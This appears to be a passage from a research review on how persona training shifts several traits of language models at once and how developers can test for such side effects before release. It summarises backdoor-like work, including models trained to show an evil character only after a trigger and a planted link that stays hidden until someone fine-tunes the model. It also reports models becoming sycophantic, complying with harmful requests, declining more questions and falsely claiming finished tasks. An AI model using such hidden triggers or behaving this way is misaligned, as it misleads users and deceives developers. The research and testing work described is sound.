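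The off-target changes in the three matrices had an average rank correlation of 0.69. If the changes follow a bell curve, a change will fall on the same side of the median in two models about three-quarters of the time. Forecasts based on two models correlated at 0.71 with the third model's results, better than any other predictor the researchers tried. Forecasts based on prompting the third model to show the trait correlated at 0.58, and those based on correlations between similar traits in people correlated at 0.32.

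Some of the shared side effects would be hard to guess. Training for cooperation made all three models more punitive and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Training for virtue ethics made all three more spiteful.

Hunter and colleagues also trained the models by reinforcement learning, with a judge's score for the trait as the reward. The side effects in each model correlated at 0.63 with forecasts from the other models trained this way, but at only 0.42 with the side effects of fine-tuning the same model on examples.

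The 0.69 should be treated with caution for two reasons. First, two of the three models are the pretrained and finished versions of Qwen3.5 9B, so only Nemotron 3 Super 120B represents a second family. Agreement between the Qwen models can't fully explain the result, because even if they agreed perfectly, their correlations with Nemotron would have to average at least 0.53. The bigger concern is that all three models learned from the same 50 examples per trait. If the cooperative answers were also compliant, every model could have learned both habits from the data. The reinforcement learning result partly addresses this, since the models wrote their own answers, but a judge that rewarded compliance as cooperation would have a similar effect.

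The models also changed in ways that didn't depend on the target trait, which may account for some of the agreement. The researchers describe the remaining disagreement as specific to each model, but they ran each combination only once, so some of it could be seed noise. The true agreement between models would be about 0.92 if repeated runs of one model correlated at 0.75, and about 0.73 if they correlated at 0.95.

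*More Than Just Style* adds evidence from two Llama and two Qwen models. It compared a "Thinking" variant of each model, trained to favor logic and consistency, with a "Feeling" variant, trained to favor empathy and personal values. In all four models, the Feeling variant judged indirect replies unclear more often, asked more questions before recommending a film and accepted fewer travel proposals. Three other differences also went in the same direction in all four models. In a seventh comparison, the Thinking variant preferred lotteries with less variable payoffs in only three of the four.

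The differences were very large in the smallest Llama model, whose Feeling variant labeled 72.4% of the indirect replies unclear, compared with 23.9% for the original model and 2.7% for the Thinking variant. The effect on task scores was less consistent than the effect on behavior. The Thinking variant always did better at interpreting indirect replies, but on a second interpretation task the effect differed between models. Some of these behaviors, such as asking more questions, may be part of the personality being trained rather than side effects.

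Using the same training data for every family, as both studies did, can also skew the comparison. When Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers instead of human-written ones, it ended up much less harmful than after ordinary fine-tuning. The same examples could be close to one family's usual answers and far from another's, so they could cause side effects of different sizes even if the links between traits were the same.

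### Steering and the human pattern

If all model families learned personality from similar human writing, their traits might be linked in the same way as people's. In people, conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism tend to go together, as do extraversion and openness. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, April 2026) tested whether models show the same links by steering 13 models up and down on each of the Big Five and scoring their short answers about everyday situations on all five traits.

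They tested four pairs of traits in each model. A pair matched the human pattern only if the two traits moved together as expected in all four cases: steering the first trait up, the first down, the second up, and the second down. Pairs matched in 24 of 52 combinations of model and pair (46%), and no model matched on all four pairs. The table shows how many models in each family matched.

| Pattern in people | Gemma 3 | Llama 3 | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 | All |
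|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness rise together | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 5 | 10 of 13 |
| Agreeableness falls as neuroticism rises | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 5 | 9 of 13 |
| Extraversion and openness rise together | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 13 |
| Conscientiousness falls as neuroticism rises | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 13 |

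The overall rate is well above the roughly 6% expected from four random signs. But it measures how closely models resemble people, not one another. The 12 of 13 models that failed to match on conscientiousness and neuroticism could all share a pattern that people don't have, or they could have failed in different ways, because one unexpected sign was enough to fail. For a few models, some of the correlations for this pair were undefined.

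Which traits moved together also varied within families. Extraversion and openness rose together in the two smallest Qwen3 models but not in the three larger ones. Two to five models per family are too few to separate the effect of family from the effect of size.

Siu and colleagues steered models to hallucinate less, that is, to stop contradicting the text they had been given, and measured the change in their political answers. The steering reduced hallucination in both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, but Gemma's answers moved to the left and Llama's to the right. Across the models, the shifts were as large as 28% to the left and 25% to the right.

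The models were more consistent in which behaviors changed most than in the direction of those changes. Social behaviors and moral and political judgments changed most on average, while reasoning scores changed by less than 2%. A developer could therefore use results from another model family to choose which behaviors to test, but not to predict the direction in which they will change.

### Persona prompts

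Whether model families agree also depends on how researchers produce the persona. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, ranked personas by how often models gave unsafe answers when playing them. When the personas came from system prompts, the rankings agreed well across four models from three families, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.96. When the researchers used activation steering instead, the rankings did not agree. Steering results may therefore not predict prompting results, or the reverse, and neither is a direct test of fine-tuning.

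*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) examined whether training changes the effects of persona prompts in the same way in different models. The prompts described a person with one of 57 attributes, such as tolerance for risk, and asked the model to choose between two answers. The effect of an attribute is the shift in the log odds of an answer when only that attribute changes. The researchers measured these effects in seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion weights, where each pair had a pretrained model and a version with further training.

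They described the change from one version to the other with multipliers, which they call gains:

$$\hat{y} = g_{ab}\,x$$

Here x is the effect before the further training, ŷ is the predicted effect after it, and g_ab is the gain for attribute a on task b. The three tasks were opinions, decisions and social judgments. In OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and task, but it weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. Training therefore did not make the model more responsive to every persona attribute, and a single gain would not fit every combination.

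Separate gains predicted the answers to new questions better than a single gain did, raising Q² by 0.031 in OLMo 3 and 0.013 in Qwen2.5. In the other five pairs, the advantage could have been due to chance. So at least two models have a modest pattern of their own that helps predict their behavior.

Borrowing another model's pattern of gains did not work. The researchers tried all 42 transfers from one pair to another, using one adjustable number to rescale the borrowed gains for the new model. The predictions were worse than with a single shared gain in 40 transfers, and significantly worse in 29. With two adjustable numbers, the predictions were no longer worse, but the median improvement was only 0.03 points. Nearly all of the remaining accuracy came from fitting those two numbers to the new model's own data.

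Noisy measurement explains little of this failure. Gains estimated from different halves of the questions agreed well, with reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.92 for the full set. By the rule above, two models with identical patterns should then correlate at 0.80 or more. The median correlation between models was 0.24. (These reliabilities reflect only the choice of questions, because the study did not repeat the models' training with new seeds.)

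The study also shows how a shared average can create false agreement. If one model has gains of 1.1 and 0.9 for two attributes and another has gains of 0.9 and 1.1, the differences between attributes are exactly opposite, but the correlation is 0.98 unless each model's average is subtracted first. When Zhou and colleagues compared gains for different prompt wordings, subtracting the average reduced the correlations from between 0.97 and 0.99 to between 0.15 and 0.63.

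Persona effects transferred between models better than the gains did. One trained model's effects, rescaled once, predicted another's with a median Q² of 0.47. Effects from the predicted model's own pretrained version were better predictors, with Q² of 0.62 to 0.79. So different models respond to personas in partly similar ways, but their training has changed those responses differently.

This conflicts less with Hunter and colleagues' findings than it seems to. They gave every model the same examples, whereas most of the models in Zhou and colleagues' study came from different developers, who used different data and methods. Differences in training, rather than in model family, may explain why the gains fail to carry over.

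How similar two model families look could also depend on which training stage a researcher compares. In three lines of models, supervised fine-tuning changed persona effects unevenly. Multiplying all the effects by a single number still left 63% to 97% of the error that came from predicting no change. For the next stage, direct preference optimization, the same method left only 22% to 31% of that error. Smaller changes are easier to describe with one number, but size doesn't seem to explain the difference in OLMo 3, where the two stages changed the effects by similar amounts.

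### Different starting points

Families may also differ because some traits have less room to rise. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, July 2026) audited 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b. It called a trait "natural" if the model already showed it strongly and steering added little, and "steerable" if steering could bring it out. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as being goal-oriented, were natural in both models. The two models' classifications were also very similar for traits of a clinician, such as empathy.

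Qwen3 and gpt-oss differed most on the 19 generic traits, which included the Big Five, humor and sycophancy. In Qwen3, 16 were steerable and 3 were natural. In gpt-oss, 7 were steerable, 7 were natural and 4 resisted steering, and the method couldn't be applied to the remaining trait. Training that raises one of these traits in Qwen3 might therefore have little room to raise it in gpt-oss. This comparison calls for caution because gpt-oss was also the judge and scored its own answers.

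Zeng and colleagues then steered Qwen3 toward two generic traits at once, for all 171 pairs. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both weakened in 40, all of which combined two steerable traits. The researchers did not test pairs in gpt-oss, so their results don't show whether traits that are natural in that model also avoid weakening each other.

Two models with the same average score can have different weaknesses. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked two small models trivia questions and then objected to their correct answers in four ways. The table shows how often each model switched to a wrong answer, in percent.

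| The user's objection | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the model is sure | 49.7 | 37.8 |
| Says that everyone else disagrees | 42.1 | 45.1 |
| Claims to be an expert | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| Is upset by the answer | 37.7 | 52.4 |
| Average | 41.8 | 43.1 |

Simple doubt swayed Qwen more than emotional objections did, while Llama showed the opposite pattern. Both differences were statistically significant. Llama also gave up its answer without offering another in 8.2% of cases, about six times as often as Qwen. Neither model had persona training. The two also answered partly different questions, so the comparisons within each model are stronger evidence than those between them. Still, a developer who tested warm versions of both with only one kind of objection could easily reach the wrong conclusion about which is more sycophantic.

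### How far can one family stand in for another?

The evidence that traits change in the same direction across model families is fairly good when the families receive the same training data. The five warm models of Ibrahim and colleagues also fit this pattern, since all of them became less accurate on average. There are exceptions, such as the political shifts under steering. A difference in direction between families matters more to a developer than a difference in size.

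There is moderate evidence, mainly from Hunter and colleagues, that side effects rank similarly by size across model families, but almost no evidence that the sizes themselves match. Forecasts for a new family can suggest which side effects to look for first, but they aren't precise enough to replace testing. Mukherjee and colleagues worked on what should be an easier problem, forecasting how a single trait spreads to new topics, and their forecasts for a fifth model were typically off by about ten percentage points. There is also no agreed list of traits to compare yet, since the four factors that *Persona Cartography* found in Llama only partly replicated in other models.

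Most of these studies use a few open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, and many measure steering or prompting. The results may not hold for much larger commercial models, which also go through more rounds of training. Nemotron, with 120 billion parameters, is the only large model in these studies that researchers fine-tuned for many different traits.

A better experiment need not be bigger than the existing ones. Training ten personas in four families with five seeds each would take 200 runs, and a control in every family would add 20. The total of 220 is slightly fewer than the 240 runs in Hunter and colleagues' main experiment. The new experiment would cover fewer traits, but it would show how much of the disagreement between families is noise.

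## Why do traits move together, and can the link be broken?

Traits probably move together for several reasons at once. Some links seem to come from directions inside the model that represent a whole character, and some training methods pass on habits that nobody can find in the data. Researchers have deliberately created a link between two traits and weakened another link, but only in small models. They have tested few of the possible remedies for side effects.

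### Four explanations

Suppose a model agrees with more of its users' mistakes after developers train it to be warm. The table lists four possible explanations for this link and what each predicts.

| Source of the link | How it could connect warmth and agreement | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | Warm people in the pretraining data also tend to agree | The pretrained model already has the link |
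| Human raters | Raters prefer answers that are both warm and agreeable | The link grows when the model trains on human preferences |
| Shared directions | One direction in the activations stands for a friendly, accommodating character | Steering along it changes both traits, and blocking it weakens the link |
| The pipeline or the judge | The training method raises agreement whatever the tone, or the judge mistakes warmth for agreement | A matched control changes too, or the link disappears with a different method or judge |

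More than one of these explanations can be true. For instance, pretraining on human text might create a direction that raters then strengthen. But the explanations call for different remedies, since better raters would do little to break a link that comes from pretraining.

### Human text

Feng and colleagues found that a model's directions for "nervous" and "careless" were similar. They suggest this is because writers often describe anxious people as distracted or clumsy.

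Trait directions can form very early in pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for four persona vectors (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in saved versions of OLMo 3 7B. The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the finished assistant. They changed later, and their cosine similarity with the final pretrained versions was only about 0.3. Humor had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

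This shows that directions for single traits exist before assistant training, but not that the traits are already linked. A more direct test would be to steer a pretrained model toward warmth and count how often it then agrees with false claims. Human text is unlikely to fully explain the links, because Blas and colleagues found that the links in steered models matched those in people only about half the time.

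### Human raters

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a bias in raters can reach the model. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with a user's false belief, the reward model learns to score those answers higher, and training then makes them more common. For a single prompt, their result can be written as

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

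where p is the probability of agreeing before training and q the probability after it. The number m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over the others. Here r is the reward and β is the price of moving away from the original model.

For example, suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, every other answer scores 0, and β is 1. Training multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 2.7. A model that agreed 20% of the time would then agree about 40% of the time, but one that agreed 1% of the time would reach only 2.7%. If a model already gives the right answer almost every time, a biased reward has little agreement to amplify. The average reward can also be misleading, because a few agreeing answers with very high scores can raise m₁ even if most agreeing answers score badly.

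The theory explains how raters could cause sycophancy, but not how much they actually cause. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B from each stage of training. The table shows the sycophancy scores in percent, averaged over the three models.

| Behavior | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
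|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 68 | 55 | 52 |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 72 | 85 | 89 |
| Social sycophancy, such as comforting users or accepting their assumptions | 47 | 78 | 79 |

Most of the increase in the last two rows came before preference training, which raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The first row is less certain, because Yao and colleagues found with a different test that pretrained models mostly keep their correct answers.

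These results don't rule out human raters as a cause of sycophancy, though. For OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the preference data came largely from language models choosing between answers, or from a rule that always preferred one model's answers to another's. So although the study shows that preference training isn't needed for most of the sycophancy in these models, it doesn't show what would happen with biased human raters.

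Raters also can't have directly influenced Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth training, because it used no ratings. Any influence they had must have come through the models' earlier training or through GPT-4o, which wrote the warm answers.

### The judge and the pipeline

The increase in social sycophancy may partly be an increase in friendliness. Half of the combined score on ELEPHANT, the test used to measure sycophancy, is based on how often replies validate the user's feelings, which a reply can do while still disagreeing with the user.

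*FIGS* gives an example in which the assistant sympathizes with a user over an awkward situation but also tells them that promising someone a job had "created real harm". ELEPHANT's validation scorer flagged this reply as sycophantic. This resembles the halo effect, in which a rater's impression of one trait influences their judgment of others.

*FIGS* tests judges for this error with 50 pairs of replies. The replies in each pair have the same warm opening and reasoning, but one reaches the conclusion that the facts support and the other endorses the one the user wants to hear. A good judge should flag only the second.

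The training pipeline can also change a trait that never appears in the training data. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (August 2026) traced a case in OLMo 3 7B. They challenged answers that the model had gotten right, for example by asking "Are you sure?". The model gave up 12% of its correct answers after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after direct preference optimization (DPO).

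Preference training apparently made OLMo more like Qwen3 32B, including in how often it gives up correct answers. In nearly half of the roughly 260,000 training examples, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one, so OLMo was trained on the difference between them. Qwen3 32B gives up correct answers 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. The data had looked neutral because only 11 examples showed a user correcting a fact, and the assistant did not wrongly give in during any of them.

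To test this, Blank and colleagues trained OLMo on only these pairs, and it abandoned 35% of its correct answers. When they swapped the labels so that training favored the smaller model's answers, the rate fell to 0.6%. Both runs used the same prompts and answers, so the difference must come from which model's answers the training favored.

A bias toward agreement in the labels doesn't explain the result. The preferred answers agreed with users slightly less often than the rejected ones did (5.9% versus 6.4%). When only one answer in a pair accepted a user's false claim, it was the preferred answer just 10.6% of the time. Removing up to 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible didn't help, which suggests that many examples each contribute a little to the signal.

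Six other training objectives that contrast preferred and rejected answers raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase.

Yang and colleagues found a much smaller rise in OLMo 3 at the same stage, from 60.5% to 63.8%, probably because they used open-ended questions and stronger objections. Both groups found a decrease in Tülu 3, whose preferred and rejected answers came from a wide pool of models. The effect of preference training therefore seems to depend on where the answers came from.

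The same could happen in Maiya and colleagues' character training, where the small model might pick up other habits of its larger teacher along with the persona.

### Directions that stand for a character

The best evidence for shared directions comes from research on emergent misalignment. In OpenAI's paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) analyzed GPT-4o's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks them down into a small number of active features, each with its own direction. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features in total.

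The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice and picked out 1,000 features that became more active. They steered the original model with each and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters.

Adding this feature's direction made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. According to OpenAI, subtraction almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but worked less well in the model trained on bad legal advice.

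Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation to Marks and colleagues. A model can fit training data that contains bad car advice by strengthening a character who would give such advice. That character also has other habits, so the model starts recommending bank robbery to people who need money.

More than one feature drives this behavior. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. A developer who suppressed only the toxic persona feature could still have a model that gets its facts wrong.

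*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of character by changing the training data. A latent variable is something not directly observed that would explain why several behaviors change together. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on answers to questions about health, careers and cars. One set of answers was merely wrong, and another came from a model instructed to be evil.

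The models trained on the evil answers became much more misaligned, with almost no change in general knowledge. Those trained on wrong answers showed almost no misalignment but lost some knowledge. So false information is neither necessary nor sufficient for broad misalignment, at least in these two models. However, the evil answers were openly malicious, so malice on other topics is the spread of one trait rather than a link between two.

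A second experiment tests the links between traits more directly. Su and colleagues trained models to show an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating character only after a trigger phrase. The trigger strongly raised the intended trait and left the other two low. If one variable for "bad character" controlled all three traits, they should have risen together. The researchers also found that activity along the evil direction rose with evil behavior, but they describe this evidence as correlational.

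### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped a much wider range of characters. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles and averaged each model's activations for every role. Then they looked for the direction along which the roles differed most.

In all three models, this direction ran from dramatic characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as consultant and evaluator, which are close to the model's ordinary behavior. The roles fell in a very similar order across models, with correlations above 0.92. The next two directions were less similar across models.

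The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation as an ordinary assistant minus its average over the roles. This direction already has some meaning before post-training. When the researchers added it to pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama, both models more often described themselves as friendly and helpful, and as working in jobs such as therapist or consultant. Other changes differed between the two models, with Gemma describing itself less often as outgoing or anxious and Llama less often as creative or curious. This is better evidence for the human text explanation than the early persona vectors are, because one direction changed several traits in a pretrained model.

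To keep a finished model in character, Lu and colleagues used activation capping:

$$h \leftarrow h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0)$$

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the model is at 3, the formula adds 2v and moves it to 5. If the model is at 7, nothing changes.

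The researchers tested capping on Qwen and Llama with prompts that told the model to play a harmful character. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the capping settings partly by their results on these same tests, so results on new tests might be somewhat worse.

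A cap that blocks harmful characters could also weaken a persona that the developer wants, because flippant and sarcastic characters are far from the default assistant too. Lu and colleagues did not test capping on models with a trained persona, and their four ability tests did not cover over-refusal.

Conversations about a user's emotional problems also moved models away from the Assistant, while coding conversations kept them near it. This might help explain why some of Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made more errors with sad users, but nobody has shown that those models moved along this axis.

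### Making and breaking a link on purpose

If a link between traits depends on an internal state, a researcher should be able to attach a new trait to that state. One researcher did this in 2026 by freezing the adapter and training the base model's weights, the reverse of usual adapter training.

In the first experiment, the researcher trained an adapter that made Qwen2.5 3B write in capital letters. The researcher then froze the adapter and, with it attached, trained the model's own weights on answers from a model that claimed to love owls. In alternate batches, the researcher detached the adapter and trained the weights on the model's normal answers. With the adapter removed, the trained model behaved normally. But training a fresh adapter for capital letters brought out the love of owls, and so did steering the model toward capital letters. A system prompt asking for capitals mostly did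 not, so the link seems to depend on more than the visible style.

The researcher then linked owls to a misaligned persona in Qwen2.5 7B, using an adapter trained on bad financial advice. A new adapter trained on the same financial data made the model name the owl as its favorite animal 91.7% of the time. With two other sets of bad advice that were not used to create the link, the rates were 64.2% and 74.2%. Different kinds of bad advice must therefore put the model into partly the same internal state, as the persona explanation predicts.

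A related method weakens a link that already exists. In each of five rounds, the researcher trained a fresh adapter on bad medical advice, then trained the weights beneath it so that the model, with the adapter attached, answered ordinary prompts as the original model would. Training on batches without the adapter preserved the model's normal behavior. The table shows how often, in percent, the model misbehaved when later trained on bad advice.

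| Bad advice used in training | On the same topic, before | On the same topic, after | Broad misalignment, before | Broad misalignment, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 56 | 46 | 26 | 11 |
| Financial | 90.3 | 91.9 | 50.9 | 26 |
| Sports | 89.5 | 90.8 | 21.5 | 8.9 |

Broad misalignment fell by about half or more in every case, including financial and sports advice, which the method never used. The trained behavior fell much less for medical advice and not at all for financial and sports advice. This suggests that the method weakened the link between the trained behavior and broad misalignment instead of just making the model harder to train.

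The models are small, and the work is by a single author, who describes it as a proof of concept. The author did not test whether removing the link harmed other desirable behavior. The method also leaves the bad advice in place, so a developer who relies on broad questions to detect bad training data would have less warning. The owl experiment shows that someone could publish a model that behaves normally until another developer fine-tunes it.

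### Changing the training objective

A developer could instead choose a training method that changes the model's character less. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (January 2026) compared six training objectives. They trained models on harmless tasks, such as school mathematics, and then asked them questions that measure narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

After long training on mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B gave more answers typical of these traits under supervised fine-tuning, DPO and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting adds explicit requests for bad behavior to some training prompts, so that the model learns to associate that behavior with the request. The number of such answers did not measurably change under fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from the original model, or under odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which combines supervised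 fine-tuning with a comparison of preferred and rejected answers.

The ORPO model was stable, but at the longest training length it solved only 60.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 73.5% for inoculation prompting. The penalty also limited how much the models learned.

Vennemeyer and colleagues checked for some side effects and found that scores for truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias mostly stayed stable, while resistance to jailbreaks varied more. In models trained on mathematics, averaged over all training lengths, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time after ORPO, 8.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 11.5% with the penalty. An objective that kept the questionnaire answers stable could still make a model easier to attack. On the other three datasets, the differences between objectives were within the margin of error.

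It's unclear how much of ORPO's advantage comes from the objective itself, because its training data included unsafe answers to avoid, while the data for ordinary supervised fine-tuning did not. The study also didn't train any personas. ORPO was one of the objectives that transmitted sycophancy in Blank and colleagues' experiments, so it can protect one part of a model's character while changing another.

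### Changing the data

If the assistant rarely disagrees with users in warm training examples, a developer can add examples in which it does. Shi and colleagues came close to testing this with their smaller dataset, in which the assistant was warm to users in distress, firm with mistaken users and direct on technical tasks.

Sycophancy fell only slightly. The share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 3.7% to 9.6% in Llama, from 6.4% to 7.9% in Qwen and from 4.3% to 5.6% in DeepSeek. All three models still chose the sycophantic option more than 90% of the time. In DeepSeek, warm answers to the same prompts produced the same gain, so the firm tone may have contributed nothing.

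This remedy has been checked the most broadly for side effects, with 11 tests, and some showed harm. Llama's score on the HumanEval programming tasks fell from 43% to 32%, and Qwen's share of safe answers fell from 93% to 85%. With warm answers to the same prompts, Llama's programming score rose to 50%. The other two models' programming scores differed by at most three points between the two tones. In the larger ShareGPT experiment, programming scores with warm answers were equal to those with the original answers or up to five points higher. Tone therefore seems to have had little effect on programming scores in most of these comparisons, except for the large difference in Llama, which came from a single training run.

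Firm replies are also not quite what developers of warm assistants want. The pairs in *FIGS* suggest a better kind of example. If the preferred and rejected answers are equally warm and differ only in whether the conclusion is honest, preference training would not reward lower warmth. *FIGS* uses its pairs to test judges, though, so it is still unclear whether such training would work.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training a model to disagree can leave it less able to change its answer when it should.

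Blank and colleagues recommend taking preferred and rejected answers from models with similar levels of sycophancy. Training on the part of OLMo's data that came from a varied pool of models increased sycophancy less than half as much as usual. Their approach probably takes few extra resources, but they measured only one kind of sycophancy, and equally sycophantic models may still differ in warmth or caution.

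Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps such agreement from rising during preference training. The penalty would not remove sycophancy that the model already has, and the developer would need a reliable way to recognize false beliefs.

Preventative steering and training only the later layers also work better for some traits than for others. For now, a developer who uses any of these remedies has to test the result as carefully as the original persona.

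## How should a developer check for side effects before release?

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it in ChatGPT, because the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. The update had done well in testing, but no release test measured sycophancy. To avoid a similar mistake, a developer can first decide which changes would block the release, then run a fixed set of tests on the original model, the persona model and a matched control. After that, the developer can look for changes that the tests don't cover.

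### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night as a quick fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A developer should therefore test the finished model as well as each change.

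The results of OpenAI's automated tests, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. So did those of an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. But an A/B test based on users' approval is a poor check for sycophancy, because if people like being agreed with, a more sycophantic model will get better ratings.

The main warning came from expert testers who talked with the model before launch. Some said its behavior "felt" slightly off, although nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

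Afterwards, OpenAI said that problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception could block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test results were good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

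### What system cards report in 2026

The clearest recent example of a possible personality trade-off is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's tests published with its release in June. Compared with Sonnet 4.6, the new model was less sycophantic but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, meaning discouraging, dismissive or moralizing ones. Anthropic thinks the two changes may be linked. Internal testers also found the model cooler and more reserved in personal conversations.

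Over-refusal stayed about the same, so a refusal test alone would have missed the more discouraging tone. Sonnet 5 also gave fewer wrong answers on a factual test (26.5%, down from 35.0%), but it declined to answer more questions than any other model in the comparison. A developer who counted only wrong answers would not see how often it declined.

Improving one behavior doesn't always worsen another. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones. Anthropic reported mixed results the same month for Claude Mythos 5.1, which cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 but was less likely than previous models to invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task.

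In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) described new default models for ChatGPT. In simulated conversations with difficult users, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies about self-harm were acceptable, a statistically significant drop from 96.7% for the previous model. OpenAI saw no such drop in tests with real users, so it released the model and promised to investigate why the results differed. The system card has separate sections on hallucinations and jailbreaks but none on sycophancy, though OpenAI may still test for it without publishing the results.

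Developers can also help their customers by listing changes that aren't safety problems. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a launch page from November, reports that testers found the models' communication clearer. Anthropic's separate guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, lists behavior that customers may need to adjust for, such as ending a turn before the work is done.

These documents compare complete versions of a model, which differ in much more than personality, so they show what changed but not whether character training caused it. A small team that fine-tunes one model for one persona can run a cleaner experiment.

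### Choose a fixed panel

The team should start with a panel of tests that it runs in the same way before every release. The table suggests a minimum.

| Behavior | What to count | Versions to add |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Wrong answers to questions with known answers | The user is sad |
| Sycophancy | Agreement with a user's mistake | The user is right, or objects to a correct answer |
| Harmful compliance | Harmful requests that the model answers | The user makes an emotional appeal |
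| Over-refusal | Harmless requests that the model refuses | The request sounds dangerous |
| Code | Programs that fail tests, and requests that get no code | The task comes from the team's own product |
| General ability | Errors in knowledge and mathematics | None |
| Target trait | How often people notice the intended change | The conversation is long |

The versions in which the user is right catch models that contradict everyone. The team should use at least two sets of harmful requests, since refusal benchmarks can give conflicting results about whether a model became safer. It should also add tests for rules specific to its product, such as a shop's refund policy.

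If the team can test only a few extra versions of each question, versions in which the user expresses sadness or a false belief are good choices. Ibrahim and colleagues found that both widened the gap in errors between warm and original models, while remarks about high or low stakes did not.

The team should choose its training data without seeing some of the panel's questions. Otherwise, it may gradually fix the model's answers to the panel's questions without fixing the behavior.

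### Train the comparison models

Training the persona model and the matched control three times each, with different random seeds, is a reasonable minimum. The team will release only one of the persona models, so that model's scores should decide whether it is acceptable. The other two show whether a side effect comes from the training recipe or from chance in a single run. Choosing the best of the three after testing would inflate its scores, so the team should choose the candidate before testing or retest the winner on new prompts.

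The team should also save and test each model at several points during training, in case stopping early avoids some of the harm.

### How many prompts?

Suppose the original model gets 10% of questions wrong, and the team wants to detect a rise to 15%. If each model answers a separate set of questions, the number needed per model is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)\,(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2}{d^2}$$

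where p̄ is the average of the two error rates (0.125) and d is the difference between them (0.05). For a test at the usual 5% level, z_α is 1.96. For 80% power, which means detecting a real rise of this size four times out of five, z_β is 0.84. The result is about 690 questions per model.

With 500 questions, the power is about 67%, and with 125 it is 22%. So a small test that finds no significant change is weak evidence that nothing changed.

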